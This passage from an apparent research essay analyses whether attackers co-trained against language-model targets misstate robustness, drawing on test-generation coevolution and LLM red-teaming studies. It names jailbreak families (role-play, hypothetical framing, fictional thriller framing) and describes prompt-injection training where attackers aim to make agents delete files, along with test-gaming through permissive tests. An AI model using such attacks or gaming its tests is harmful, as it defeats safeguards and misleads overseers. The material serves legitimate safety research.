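| All trusted tests | under 12% | 15.3% |

Lee and colleagues do not make this comparison, and it is approximate. The 15.3% may belong to a later version of the coder than the 62.5%, and the "under 12%" is inferred from their remark that training on GPT-4o's tests improved accuracy but left it below 12%. Still, the pass rate on generated tests rose by 25 percentage points, while true accuracy can have risen by at most 15.3 points, even if it started at zero. The generated tests overstated the coder's ability before the update, and by more afterwards.

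This need not mean that the coder overspecialised. The generated tests were easier to pass than the trusted ones from the start, so a coder improving at everything could still have gained more on them. Pagie and Mitchell's automata apparently lost some generality and their current scores were too low, whereas UTRL's coder lost very little compared with training on trusted tests and its current score was far too high. A gap between the two scores is therefore a poor guide to whether a system has overspecialised.

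When Lee and colleagues resumed the tester's training, the share of programs it caught rose from 37.5% to 44.7%. A third round brought no notable gain. The tests were also useful for judging programs by models other than the tester's training partner. Lee and colleagues had Qwen3-8B write 32 programs per problem and kept the one that passed the most generated tests. That program was correct 14.9% of the time, compared with about 8% for one chosen without tests and 20.3% for one chosen using trusted tests.

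### Tests aimed at one program

Code-A1 targets its tests more closely at a particular opponent, because its tester reads the program before writing tests for it. A trusted solution runs each test's input, and if the tester predicted the wrong output, the training program substitutes the right one. This arrangement needs two separate models, because a single model that writes both programs and tests can earn easy reward by writing tests that any program would pass. Nunez and Najafirad (2026), in *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests*, call this "permissiveness collapse". It would make current scores very high but nearly uninformative.

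Wang and colleagues trained Code-A1 at three sizes and tested the coders on three benchmarks, HumanEval+, MBPP+ and BigCodeBench. The average scores were:

| Size (parameters) | Before training | Trained on fixed human-annotated tests | Trained with Code-A1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 51.21 | 56.23 | 56.95 |
| 3 billion | 60.84 | 65.14 | 66.15 |
| 7 billion | 68.35 | 70.37 | 70.72 |

Coevolving tests did at least as well as the fixed ones at every size, though the advantage was never much more than one point. Aiming the tests at particular programs also seems to have helped, since the smallest coder's average fell from 56.95 to 55.00 when the tester was not given the program. Pagie and Mitchell's explanation would suggest the opposite, that tests aimed at one opponent's weaknesses make solutions less general. The difference may arise because a bug in one program is often a mistake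 the model would make in others too.

In an example from Wang and colleagues, the program must find all the distinct triples of numbers in a list that add up to a target. The coder's program passed all the human-annotated tests and the untrained tester's tests, but it could return the same triple more than once. After training, the tester produced lists such as −2, 1, 1, 1, 1, which exposed the bug. The coevolved tests were more accurate here than the human-annotated tests, which are only a sample of the possible tests.

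Code-A1 also has an archive called the Mistake Book. For each problem, it stores the tests that the coder failed and removes them once the coder passes them reliably. Without the archive, the smallest coder's score on HumanEval+ fell from 72.69 to 69.66 and its average from 56.95 to 55.78, below the result for the fixed tests. Wang and colleagues attribute the loss to forgetting and to overfitting the current tests.

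This is the closest any of the four systems comes to showing overspecialisation. The coder trained without the archive at first had a higher pass rate during training, but it did worse on the benchmarks. However, the archive consists of tests that the coder has failed, so including them would lower the pass rate even if the two coders were equally good. The benchmark results were also mixed, with the coder trained without the archive scoring slightly higher on MBPP+, at 63.94 against 63.33.

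Wang and colleagues' curves cannot settle the matter, because they show pass rates on the training problems, while the benchmarks contain other problems. The difference between the two pass rates would combine the effects of different tests and different problems.

In another experiment, Code-A1 trained a new coder on frozen tests from the trained tester. This coder averaged 56.75, 0.20 below full co-training and above the 56.23 for human-annotated tests. Most of Code-A1's small advantage over human-annotated tests therefore seems to come from better tests rather than from tests that adapt during training.

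### When a test can be wrong

CoCoEvo has no trusted solution or tests in the loop. From a description of the problem, a language model writes ten programs and a set of tests, and over ten rounds it combines and rewrites the programs and adds tests. Selection relies on agreement. Programs that pass exactly the same tests form a group, and each program in the group scores

√(number of programs in the group) × (number of tests they pass).

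The method selects tests on two measures. The first is the share of programs that pass the test, with more weight given to higher-scoring programs. The second is how evenly the test divides the population, and it is highest when half the programs pass. The method then discards selected tests that score below average on the first measure.

Li and colleagues evaluated the final programs on 80 recent contest problems, with an average of 644 hidden tests per problem. With the model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, CoCoEvo solved 55.75% of the problems, compared with 51.75% when the tests did not evolve and 44.00% for a program picked at random from the model's samples. CoCoEvo also did better than random picking with the three other models tested. These results show that coevolution improved scores on the hidden tests. They do not show whether scores on CoCoEvo's own tests were too high or too low, because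 Li and colleagues do not report those scores.

In one variation, Li and colleagues rewarded tests simply for making programs fail, as Hillis did, and the share of problems solved dropped to 37.00%, worse than picking a program at random. A test with the wrong expected output fails nearly every correct program, so it gets a top score, and such tests soon fill the population. Hillis did not have this problem because a sequence of numbers has only one correct order. UTRL and Code-A1 avoid it by checking every test against a trusted solution. The same problem can arise in red-teaming when a fallible judge decides whether an attack succeeded.

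Revising programs to satisfy unreliable tests can also make the programs worse. Li and colleagues tried several existing methods in which a model repairs a program after it fails tests written by the same model. With DeepSeek-V3, picking a program at random solved 69.00% of the problems, while three of these methods solved between 47.50% and 62.50%. Results were mixed with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, where one method improved on random picking by solving 48.75%, but another solved only 20.25%. Some programs evidently got worse as they adapted to their tests. However, the tests did not coevolve with the programs, and the problem was that many tests were wrong, not that they covered too little.

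Wrong tests can also make programs look better than they are. If a model misreads a problem in the same way when writing the program and the test, the wrong program passes the wrong test. *LLM-Based Test Generation*, a survey by Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), warns that agreement alone "can preserve a shared misunderstanding". *CoSPlay* (2026) tries to break such agreement. When only a few programs pass a test, it shows the model the test and a program that passed, and has it write a replacement test that avoids the same suspicious match. *ACE* (2026) uses no expected outputs and selects programs for training by how they behave on generated inputs. This avoids wrong expected outputs, but nothing in the loop establishes the right answer.

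Tests appear to catch more faults when they are written independently of the code. *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* (2026) cites a study in which tests written after the code caught 14% of its faults, while independently written tests caught 25%. Tests written after the code tend to record what the program does, including its mistakes. Even the independent tests missed three quarters of the faults, so a program could pass them all and still be wrong.

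## When an attacker's score makes a target look too robust

According to premise 2, a solution fitted to its tests has a current score above its general score. *Hardening Agentic Web Populations Through Multi-Criterion Competitive Co-Evolution* (2026) similarly predicts that a language-model defender trained only against the best attack so far can overfit to it and stay weak against others. In the evidence from programs, UTRL's generated tests were too easy for the coder, but Pagie and Mitchell's evolved bit strings were harder for the automata than random strings of the same density. Simple arithmetic shows how both can happen, and which to expect at a given point in training.

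### The gap as a sum over attack families

Attacks fall into families that rely on the same kind of weakness, such as role-play or text written in code. For each family k, let

- f_k = the rate at which the target fails on attacks from that family
- p_k = the family's share of the co-trained attacker's attempts
- q_k = the family's share of the reference set

The attacker's success rate is the sum of p_k × f_k over all families, and the reference set's success rate is the sum of q_k × f_k. Subtracting the first from the second gives

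robustness gap = Σ (q_k − p_k) × f_k.

Suppose every family has the same share of the reference set. If the attacker favours the families that work best, its success rate is higher than the reference set's and understates robustness. An attacker that favours families that seldom work overstates robustness. With K families, the gap is −K times the covariance of p_k and f_k.

Co-training pushes this covariance in opposite directions, through the same two effects that competed among the automata. The attacker shifts its attempts towards families that work, while the target's failure rate falls most in the families the attacker uses most.

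The figures in the next table are invented. The attacker makes 85% of its attempts with one family of attacks and 5% with each of the other three.

| Moment | Attacker's favourite | Failure rates on role-play, coded text, translation, false authority | Attacker's success rate | Even mix | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | Role-play | 60%, 40%, 40%, 30% | 56.5% | 42.5% | −14.0 |
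| After the target trains | Role-play | 3%, 25%, 30%, 28% | 6.7% | 21.5% | +14.8 |
| After the attacker switches | Translation | 3%, 25%, 30%, 28% | 28.3% | 21.5% | −6.8 |

The first success rate, for example, is 0.85 × 60% + 0.05 × (40% + 40% + 30%) = 56.5%. Training halves the target's failure rate on the even mix but cuts the attacker's success rate to about an eighth of what it was. When the attacker then switches to translation, its success rate quadruples, although the target has not changed.

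The target in this example improved on all four families, so it has not overspecialised, but the improvement was uneven enough to make the attacker's figure misleading. If the target had instead got worse on the other three families, with failure rates of 45%, 45% and 35%, it would have overspecialised, yet the attacker's success rate would still have dropped, to 8.8%. It would be hard to tell from the difference between 6.7% and 8.8% that the even mix would now succeed 32% of the time instead of 21.5%.

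The formula assumes that the target fails equally often on the attacker's role-play and on anyone else's. This may be false if the target has learned to recognise the attacker's particular style. Let a_k be the failure rate on the attacker's own attacks in family k, and let f_k now be the rate on the reference set's attacks in that family. The gap becomes

Σ (q_k − p_k) × f_k + Σ p_k × (f_k − a_k).

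If the newly trained target fails on 3% of its attacker's role-play attacks but 20% of other role-play attacks, the gap after training is about 19 points instead of 14.8. So a reference set that covers the right families can still miss part of the gap if the co-trained attacker wrote all the examples.

Real attackers change their mix of attacks about as much as the invented one does. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) analysed three co-training runs in which one family, hypothetical framing, grew from 7–8% of attacks in the first updates to between 41% and 74% in the last. In a further co-trained run, about 85% of the late attacks began with the same four words. These attacks succeeded 62% of the time, and the others 52%. If the reference were an even mix of the two groups, the gap would be about −3.5 points, so this repetitive attacker would slightly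 understate robustness. However, the other attacks came from the same attacker and may not represent attacks in general. A narrow attacker also need not be weak. In the first three runs, the attacks lost over a third of their variety, while their median success rate against the current target rose from 4% to 40% (Tava, 2026, *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*).

### Which side adapted last

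If an attacker adapts fully to a frozen target, it uses only the family that works best. No mix of the same families can do better, so the gap is zero or negative. When the target trains against that attacker, the success rate falls and the gap can become positive.

Most training loops alternate between these two situations. In the standard method for image classifiers, as *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (2022) describes it, the attack maximises its success against the last version of the model, and then the model adapts to that attack. Bullwinkel and colleagues also train their two models in turn, so each round gives two success rates, one from before the target's turn and one from after it. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) plots both pairings, with each new Go program against the previous adversary and each new adversary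 against that program.

The difference between the two rates can be small. In *FORK*, Man, Shang and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker and a guardrail, a model that approves or blocks an AI agent's actions. The models' weights stayed fixed, and each side instead revised a library of written advice. After each of three attacker turns, Man and colleagues compared the new attacker with the previous one against the same guardrail. The success rate rose from 35.9% to 37.5%, from 31.2% to 35.9%, and from 37.5% to 39.1%, gains of between one and three of the 65 training scenarios.

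How much each side adapts also matters. In Tava's co-trained run, the attacker took up to 128 optimisation steps for every 12 or so that the target took. Right after a target update, attacks that resembled earlier successes worked 14 points more often than other attacks, compared with 13 points when the target had not just changed. This advantage should have shrunk after updates if the target had caught up at each of its turns. With such an uneven schedule, the attacker may stay ahead even when the target has had the last turn.

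Changes in attack success rate over a whole run can also mislead, sometimes by hiding an improvement in the target. *AgentSafeEvo* (2026) co-trains an attacker with the model that runs an AI agent. The first attacker succeeded against the first target 55.81% of the time, and the last attacker succeeded against the last target 49.82% of the time, which suggests the target improved by 6 points. But the last attacker succeeded against the first target 92.59% of the time, so with the attacker held fixed, the target improved by 43 points. The first comparison greatly understates the improvement because the attacker had improved too.

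In *CHASE* (2026), the attacker's success rate rose over three rounds, from 51% to 62% to 76%, while the average harm score of the target's replies to five held-out attacks fell from 0.272 to 0.162 to 0.115. Anyone judging robustness by the attacker's success rate would have concluded that the target was getting worse. Part of the rise came from how successes were counted, since they became less harmful. The attacker's own harm score fell from 0.47 to 0.22 over the same rounds. The attacker's figures were also presumably measured before each round's defensive training, and the held-out figures after it.

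### Hard tests and familiar tests

Research on active learning has measured the same two opposing effects separately. In active learning, a developer labels only the examples that seem most informative, which tend to be hard ones. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, 2021) shows that a model's error on these examples overestimates its general error if the model was fixed in advance, but tends to underestimate it if the model trained on them. The two biases can partly cancel.

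Which bias is larger depends on how closely the model can fit its examples. Farquhar and colleagues found that the bias from choosing unusual examples was much larger for simple linear regression. The two were similar in size for a neural network that classified handwritten digits, and the bias from fitting was larger for pictures of clothing. Language models are very flexible, which suggests a large bias from fitting that would overstate robustness. This bias may be smaller in co-training, because the target sees new attacks in every round and has less opportunity to memorise particular ones than the networks in those experiments, which trained on a small, growing set of examples.

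Farquhar and colleagues also correct the first bias by giving less weight to the kinds of example that the selection favours. We can do the same with attack families by weighting each attack by q_k/p_k. In the invented example, once the target has trained, this raises the attacker's success rate from 6.7% to 21.5%, the rate for the even mix. The correction fails for any family that the attacker never uses, because there are no attempts to weight. It is also imprecise when the attacker rarely uses some families. With 1,000 attempts, each of the three neglected families gets only 50, and the standard error of the corrected figure is about 2.7 points. The correction also doesn't help if the target has learned the attacker's style within a family.

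Coevolution researchers have also found errors in both directions. Richter studied a number game in which each player is a value between 0 and 1. A player's general score is its value, and its current score is the share of sampled opponents with lower values. If the opponents are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the two scores agree on average. But a player with a value of 0.7 gets a current score of 1 if all its opponents lie between 0 and 0.5, and about 0.4 if they are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.

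In Richter's simulations, the current score frequently overestimated or underestimated the general score. The two scores were fairly close at the start of a run, when the populations were varied, but later diverged. The difference was often larger when the two populations had the same goal than when they had opposite goals. Scores can therefore mislead even without rivalry, whenever the opponents stop being a fair sample.

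Richter (2018), in *Coevolutionary intransitivity in games*, adds that the size of the error changes during a run. In one illustration, five players all play each other in repeated tournaments. One player enters three successive tournaments with ratings of 1,600, 1,630 and 1,642, but its wins fall from four to three to one, out of four games each time.

### The worst case is a separate claim

An attacker's success rate is an average of the target's failure rates on the attacks used, so it cannot exceed the highest of those rates. It therefore either overstates the target's worst-case robustness or matches it. This holds for every attacker, whether or not the target trained against it.

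In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018), Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues argue that weak attacks can make image classifiers look too robust. The true adversarial risk is the average loss when every image is given the most damaging small change allowed. A real attack finds only some of those changes, so the loss it causes is at most the true risk. Uesato and colleagues call the difference the model's "obscurity" to that attack.

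Measured robustness can be far too high even without co-training. PixelDefend, which cleans up images before a classifier sees them, had 75% accuracy under the attack in its original evaluation. Uesato and colleagues brought this below 10% with a different attack. They had much less success against adversarial training, in which a classifier keeps training on attacks computed against itself, and showed only that its true accuracy was below the 47% originally measured. An even stronger attack might still find more weaknesses, but in this comparison the original figure held up best for adversarial training, the method closest to co-training.

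A new attacker's success against a co-trained target is therefore weak evidence for the coevolution argument. *DARWIN* (2026), for instance, reports success rates of 92% to 100% for a separately evolved attacker against two co-trained defenders, but targets that never faced an attacker in training can fail just as badly. The argument requires an additional gap between a target's measured robustness and its robustness to new attackers, caused by training the target against the same attacker used to measure it.

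In the invented example, the attacker's success rate starts 3.5 points below the target's failure rate on its worst family. The gap grows to 23.3 points after the target trains, then falls to 1.7 after the attacker switches. Only the temporary increase of about 20 points comes from the target adapting to its attacker. Detecting such an increase in a real system would require a comparison with an equally capable attacker that the target had not trained against.

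Even a worst-case search covers only the attacks included in it. *Machine vs Machine* (2017) treats attack and defence as a game in which one side moves first and the other responds, and looks for the defence with the best worst-case result. But a defence optimal against gradient-based attacks was less robust against attacks generated by a neural network.

### Ordinary users, an even mix or the worst case

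Whether a figure overstates robustness also depends on what the reference set represents. Suppose that 99% of ordinary users' messages are plain requests, on which the target misbehaves 0.1% of the time, and the other 1% are attacks spread evenly over the four families. The invented example then gives these failure rates:

| Moment | Attacker's success rate | Ordinary users | Even mix | Worst family |
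|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 56.5% | 0.5% | 42.5% | 60% |
| After the target trains | 6.7% | 0.3% | 21.5% | 30% |
| After the attacker switches | 28.3% | 0.3% | 21.5% | 30% |

The attacker's figure makes the target look far too fragile in all three rows when compared with what ordinary users would experience, and too robust in all three when compared with the worst family. When it is compared with the even mix, the direction of the error depends on the stage of training. People who disagree about whether a co-trained attacker overstates robustness may therefore agree about every measurement but be using different references.

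Popovici's distinction between the best average and the best worst case covers part of this choice, but an average also needs weights. The weights in an even mix depend on how someone divides attacks into families. If role-play counted as three families instead of one, the even mix would succeed 15.3% of the time after the target trains, not 21.5%. The gap would shrink from 14.8 points to 8.6 without any change in either model.

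Chouldechova and colleagues argue that researchers should settle such choices before comparing success rates. They want a threat model to specify what counts as success, which goals attackers pursue and how often, and what resources and information attackers can use. Two rates are comparable only if the quantities they estimate are comparable. Their analogy is a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under an old one. A robustness gap has the same flaw if the reference attacks had easier goals than the co-trained attacker, because the difference would reflect the goals as well as the attacks.

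### Whether a good adaptive attacker closes the gap

A co-trained attacker keeps adapting, so it may find whatever weakness the target's training has left. In the invented example, it does so by switching to translation, and its score then no longer overstates the target's robustness. Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that defences should be tested against attackers who adapt their strategy to counter them and spend considerable resources doing so.

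The objection is right about an attacker that has fully adapted to the final version of the target, but co-training doesn't guarantee such an attacker. If co-training ends with an update to the target, the last attacker has adapted only to an earlier version. This is easy to fix by freezing the target and training the attacker against it for another round.

Ensuring that the attacker finds the remaining weakness is harder. It earns reward only for attacks it writes, so it cannot learn that translation works if it never tries it. Tava's attackers write 16 attacks for each goal and learn from which ones succeed. If each attack is an independent draw, a family that makes up 5% of an attacker's attacks appears at least once in 56% of these groups of 16, and one that makes up 0.1% appears in fewer than 2%. An attacker that has nearly abandoned a family may therefore take a long time to discover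 that those attacks work.

The most recently adapted attacker is also not necessarily the strongest available. In FORK, the attacker that emerged right after the third guardrail update was weaker against that guardrail than one from two turns earlier, though the ranking is uncertain with 65 scenarios. Man and colleagues keep all past attackers because older ones can be stronger.

The standard way to describe this limit in research on games is through exploitability, which is how badly a strategy does against its worst possible opponent. Computing it exactly is infeasible in large games, so Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, train an opponent against the frozen strategy instead. Their estimates converged to the exact values in small games, but in large games nobody can check how close the trained opponent comes to the worst possible one. *Beyond Reasoning*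 (2025) therefore treats the result for its poker program as a lower bound on exploitability. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) obtains three opponents by different methods and reports the result of the strongest, but still calls it a lower bound. A fresh attacker that succeeds shows that the target is at least that vulnerable, but one that fails may only have searched badly.

A fully successful attacker would instead overstate the average failure rate. Its success rate would approach the failure rate on the worst family, which is 30% in the example, while the even mix succeeds 21.5% of the time. This also makes comparisons between targets unfair. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied test sets built to be hard for one language model. These sets lowered other models' scores too, but disproportionately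 affected the model they were built against. Likewise, an attacker that has just adapted to one target could make it look less robust than another model that is equally weak elsewhere.

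## Whether attackers narrow when trained against a changing target

According to premise 3, attacker-target co-training works the same way as solution-test coevolution. In the five-number version of the number game, solutions overspecialised when the tests no longer covered every ability that mattered. If co-trained attackers also come to rely on a few kinds of attack, their targets get little practice against the rest. In measurements by several groups, co-trained attackers often narrowed in this way, but so did attackers trained against a fixed target, usually faster.

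### How AdvGRPO rewards an attacker

Bullwinkel and colleagues call their training loop AdvGRPO, after group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method of reinforcement learning. GRPO compares each attempt with other attempts at the same task. In the single-turn version of AdvGRPO, the attacker writes eight prompts for each harmful objective. If prompt i earns reward r_i, its advantage is

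(r_i − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation.

Training makes prompts with a positive advantage more likely and prompts with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If one of eight prompts succeeds, its advantage is about +2.6 and each failure gets about −0.4. If seven succeed, each success gets about +0.4 and the one failure gets about −2.6. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero.

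AdvGRPO's rewards are the judge's grades for the target's reply and for the attacker's prompt, not just 1 or 0. AdvGRPO computes a separate advantage for each reward before combining the advantages, so that rewards with little variation still count. None of the rewards depends on whether the attacker has used the same approach before.

In co-training, the attacker and the target take turns of ten training steps each, for up to 500 steps.

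### A target that wins from the start

The attacker trains alone at first, which is meant to prevent disengagement. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the target dominated when both models began untrained, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than discovering new ones. Cartlidge's account of coevolution predicts this when one side has the easier task. When the target dominates, nearly every attack gets a grade close to zero, so the attacker learns little about which attacks are better. For example, if each attempt has an independent 4% chance of success, only 28% of groups of eight attempts contain any success.

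Disengagement in AdvGRPO was partial. Without the head start, training remained stable, but the targets were less robust on average, and their robustness varied widely between runs. A low attack success rate in such a run would be poor evidence of robustness, since the target has faced only weak attacks.

Attackers can also avoid disengagement without a head start. In three co-training runs by Tava, the attackers began untrained, and the share of their groups containing both successes and failures rose from 39% at the start to 89% by the end. Tava's attackers took many more training steps than their targets, which probably helped.

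### New wordings of the same approach

Bullwinkel and colleagues found that their attackers settled on a few framings. Without a countermeasure, an attacker almost always presented the harmful request as material for a thriller or crime novel.

They tried two remedies based on entropy, which here measures how unpredictable each next piece of the attacker's text is. One remedy rewarded unpredictability at the start of an attack whenever entropy fell too low. The other adjusted the training updates so that those raising entropy and those lowering it would balance. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained three attackers for 200 steps each, then had them write eight attacks per objective:

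| | No remedy | Entropy reward | Balanced updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final entropy | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
| Attack success rate | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |
| Overlap in wording (lower means more varied) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Distance in meaning (higher means more varied) | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

The entropy reward increased variety a little but lowered attack success by ten points. Bullwinkel and colleagues read samples of the attacks and judged the added variety superficial. The attacker used documentaries and training courses as well as novels, but it still placed every request in a harmless-looking fictional or professional setting. A stronger entropy reward made the attacks incoherent. Unpredictable wording does not ensure a variety of strategies, because an attacker can word the same strategy in many ways.

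This comparison can't show that coevolution narrows attackers, because all three trained against the same frozen model, GPT-4.1.

Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *DACE*, define the problem in terms of strategies instead of wording. They sort attacks into a grid of 12 kinds of harm and 10 styles, which gives 120 cells. If p_b is the share of attacks in cell b, the attacker's variety is

−Σ p_b log p_b / log 120.

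The result is 1 when attacks are spread evenly over the grid and 0 when they all fall in one cell. An even spread over just 12 cells gives 0.52. Yu and colleagues say an attacker's strategies have collapsed when this figure drops below a chosen threshold. The figure depends on the choice of grid, just as the evenness of a mix of attacks depends on the choice of families.

### Variety with changing and frozen targets

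Tava measured variety without a grid. A separate model, called an encoder, converts each attack into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Let d_b(u) be the average distance between the attacks written for goal b after the attacker's update number u. Diversity retention is then

Σ d_b(u) / Σ d_b(0),

where both sums run over the same goals. A value of 0.75 means that the attacker has lost a quarter of its original variety.

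In the first study, the attacker was Qwen2.5-14B and the target was the smaller Phi-4-mini. The attacker's reward was 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, with nothing added for novelty or quality. The attacker was updated twice for each of the target's 12 updates. After each of its 24 updates, it wrote eight attacks for each of 26 goals outside its training set.

Final retention in the three runs was 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63. In two runs variety rose before it fell, reaching 1.41 after the first update in one and 1.66 after the second update in the other. Part of the later fall came from attacks getting longer, since longer texts tend to score as more similar on this measure. Comparing only attacks of similar length raises the final figures to 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72. Tava saw interim results before choosing when to stop, which may slightly exaggerate the decline.

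These runs had no frozen target for comparison, so Tava added one in a second study of three runs with the same starting models and random seed. One run used co-training, another kept the target frozen, and the third used co-training with half the attacker's learning rate.

| | Co-trained | Frozen target | Co-trained, half learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention after 12 attacker updates | 0.891 | 0.496 | 0.995 |
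| Retention after 24 | 0.552 | 0.519 | 0.705 |
| First update with retention below 0.75 | 16 | 10 | 19 |
| Success against the original target after 12 | 50% | 61% | 16% |
| Success against the original target after 24 | 84% | 67% | 53% |

The changing target seems to have delayed narrowing by about six updates without preventing it. Slower learning does not fully explain the delay, because when 50–60% of attacks succeeded, average retention was 0.87 with co-training and 0.64 with the frozen target. Once at least 70% succeeded, the averages were much closer, at 0.55 and 0.51.

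The size of the delay is uncertain because each condition had only one run. The co-trained and frozen runs had identical settings until the target's first update, yet their retention already differed by 0.16 by then. The frozen run also began with two unusually large updates, which may have made it narrow sooner. The co-trained run's retention of 0.891 is unusually high compared with the first study's three co-trained runs, which had retention of 0.70, 0.76 and 0.70 after 12 updates. The average of all four co-trained runs is 0.76, which is still well above 0.496 but makes the effect look smaller.

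Attackers can also narrow without concentrating on one family of attacks. In one run from the first study, 79% of the final successes used hypothetical framing. In another, successes were spread over four main families, the largest with 32%, yet both attackers had lost about the same amount of variety. In one run, the mix of families became more balanced while attacks within each family became more alike, with the average distance between them falling from 0.208 to 0.130.

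This kind of narrowing affects a different part of the robustness gap. It makes the attacker's style easier for the target to learn, so a_k, the failure rate on the attacker's own attacks, could fall below the rate on other attacks from the same family. Counting families would not reveal this, because p_k, the share of attempts from each family, need not change.

### Why a reward for success favours repetition

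An attacker rewarded only for success gets the same reward for repeating a successful attack as for finding a new one. This gives it no incentive to keep a framing that works less often, even if that framing exposes a different weakness.

A simple model shows how quickly this can reduce variety. Let p_k be the share of attacks that use framing k, f_k its success rate and f̄ the overall success rate. Suppose that each update changes the share to

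p_k × f_k / f̄.

Shares change the same way in an evolving population if tests reproduce in proportion to their scores. A framing that succeeds more often than average spreads, and the rest decline.

Late in Tava's co-trained run, attacks with the most common opening succeeded 62% of the time, and the others succeeded 52% of the time. If two framings succeeded at these rates, each update in the model would multiply the odds of the better one by 62/52. Over 24 updates, its share would rise from 10% to 88%, even though the alternative would still work more than half the time. This is an illustration, not a prediction, because GRPO's updates are more complicated and the real success rates changed during training.

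Tava's records show a similar pattern. In all 72 attacker updates of the first study, the successful attacks were more alike than the attacks as a whole. In the second study's co-trained run, attacks without the common opening had a negative average advantage from updates 17 to 21, although late in the run about half of them succeeded. GRPO can make an attack less likely even if it often works, when the attacks it is compared with work more often.

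Tava also tested other explanations for the narrowing. Limiting how many attacks entered each update made little difference. Very large updates could not be the main cause, because the run with half the learning rate had only small updates and still narrowed. Tava did not change the reward, so the evidence that the reward caused the narrowing is only correlational. It is also unclear why the common opening had an advantage. It may have exploited a weakness in the target, or the judge may have been more likely to count attacks that used it as successes.

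The model also suggests that a changing target would preserve variety if it learned to resist the common framing until that framing worked less often than the alternatives. The framing's share would then begin to fall. In Tava's co-trained run, the target's updates were apparently too weak for this. From the seventh update on, the common opening kept an advantage of 5 to 16 points, and the results with the frozen target were similar.

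In this run, the narrow attacker did not make its target look robust. Each of the target's training examples paired a desired response (a refusal for attacks, an answer for harmless requests) with an undesired one. By the last rounds, the target favoured the desired response more strongly than the original model did on every recent example that Tava checked, yet 57–65% of the attacker's training attempts still succeeded. Narrowing can produce a falsely reassuring success rate only if the target also learns to resist the attacks that its attacker repeats.

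### One changing target or several different ones

Other experiments found a larger and more lasting benefit from a changing target. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* introduces Self-RedTeam, a self-play method in which one model learns to attack and defend at the same time. The paper compares this method with an attacker trained against a fixed target and sorts the attacks into 35 tactics. The fixed-target attacker used a single tactic for 86.3% of its attacks, whereas no tactic exceeded 30% under self-play. The effective number of tactics, which gives less weight to rare ones, was 1.9 with the fixed target and 4.6 with self-play. Measured by distance in meaning, the self-play attacks were 17.8% more diverse.

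However, a changing target was not enough by itself to keep attacks varied. In Self-RedTeam, the model normally reasons privately before it attacks or replies. Without this step, self-play produced less varied attacks than training against the fixed target did.

Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TriPlay-RL*, train an attacker, a target and a judge in turn. The attacker earns reward for succeeding against several models and for preserving the meaning of the original request. It loses reward when a new attack resembles earlier successes in wording or meaning. Tan and colleagues removed this diversity penalty, the iterative training of the other two models, or both. They scored output diversity as 1 minus the average of two measures of similarity:

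| Version | Output diversity | Success against an easier model | Success against a harder model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.588 | 85.4% | 6.6% |
| No diversity penalty | 0.514 | 90.9% | 6.0% |
| No iterative training | 0.156 | 95.1% | 2.8% |
| Neither | 0.004 | 98.2% | under 3% |

The easier model was Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B and the harder one was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Iterative training contributed much more to variety than the penalty did. But removing iterative training froze both the judge and the target, and an attacker may narrow by exploiting the quirks of an unchanging judge. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the effect of a changing target.

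The less varied attackers succeeded more often against the easier model but less often against the harder one. A high success rate against one target is therefore weak evidence that an attacker covers many weaknesses.

OpenAI trained GPT-Red with a much larger version of self-play, mainly on prompt injection. Wallace and colleagues describe one round as follows:

1. The training program picks a task, such as a coding job, and one of several target models.
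2. It chooses a goal for the attacker, such as deleting files, and a place where the attacker may insert text, such as a web page or email that the target will read.
3. The attacker tries out drafts on the target, sees the results and submits a final attack.
4. The program gives zero reward if the attack breaks the rules. Otherwise, it inserts the attack and lets the target continue its task.
5. The attacker earns reward for reaching its goal, and the target for resisting the attack and completing the task.
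6. Both models update.

In preliminary experiments with a single target, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, even though the target was also training. Adding more targets, especially ones that resisted different types of attack, encouraged the attacker to look for each target's particular weakness. Wallace and colleagues demonstrated this by training an attacker against nine frozen models and replaying the attacks it found for each model against the other eight. Many of these attacks did not transfer well.

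Those nine models never changed, so a changing target can't explain the variety. An attacker facing several different models can benefit from keeping several approaches if no single one works on all of them. It can also choose among them during an attempt, since it sees how the target responds to its drafts. The replay test shows that the attacker adapted its attacks to each model, but not how varied the attacks on any one model were.

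Wallace and colleagues also report that attackers trained alone were more likely to narrow and did worse against models they hadn't trained against. The paper gives no measurements of variety for this comparison.

### Rewards for variety

If the reward causes narrowing, changing the reward should reduce it. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) describes attackers that earned extra reward for differing from a set of reference attacks. Their success rate fell slightly in the domain they had trained on but rose outside it, and their successful attacks were more varied. However, the extra reward made training collapse under some settings, including those that had worked best without it.

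Yu and colleagues argue that an attacker can earn such rewards just by rewording the same strategy. They instead reward attacks from cells of their grid that are rare in an archive of successful attacks. An attack from the rarest cell earns the full bonus if it succeeds and half if it fails, which encourages some exploration even when attacks fail. The bonus does not shrink as the archive grows, because the program scores each attack's contribution relative to the largest that any attack could make at that point.

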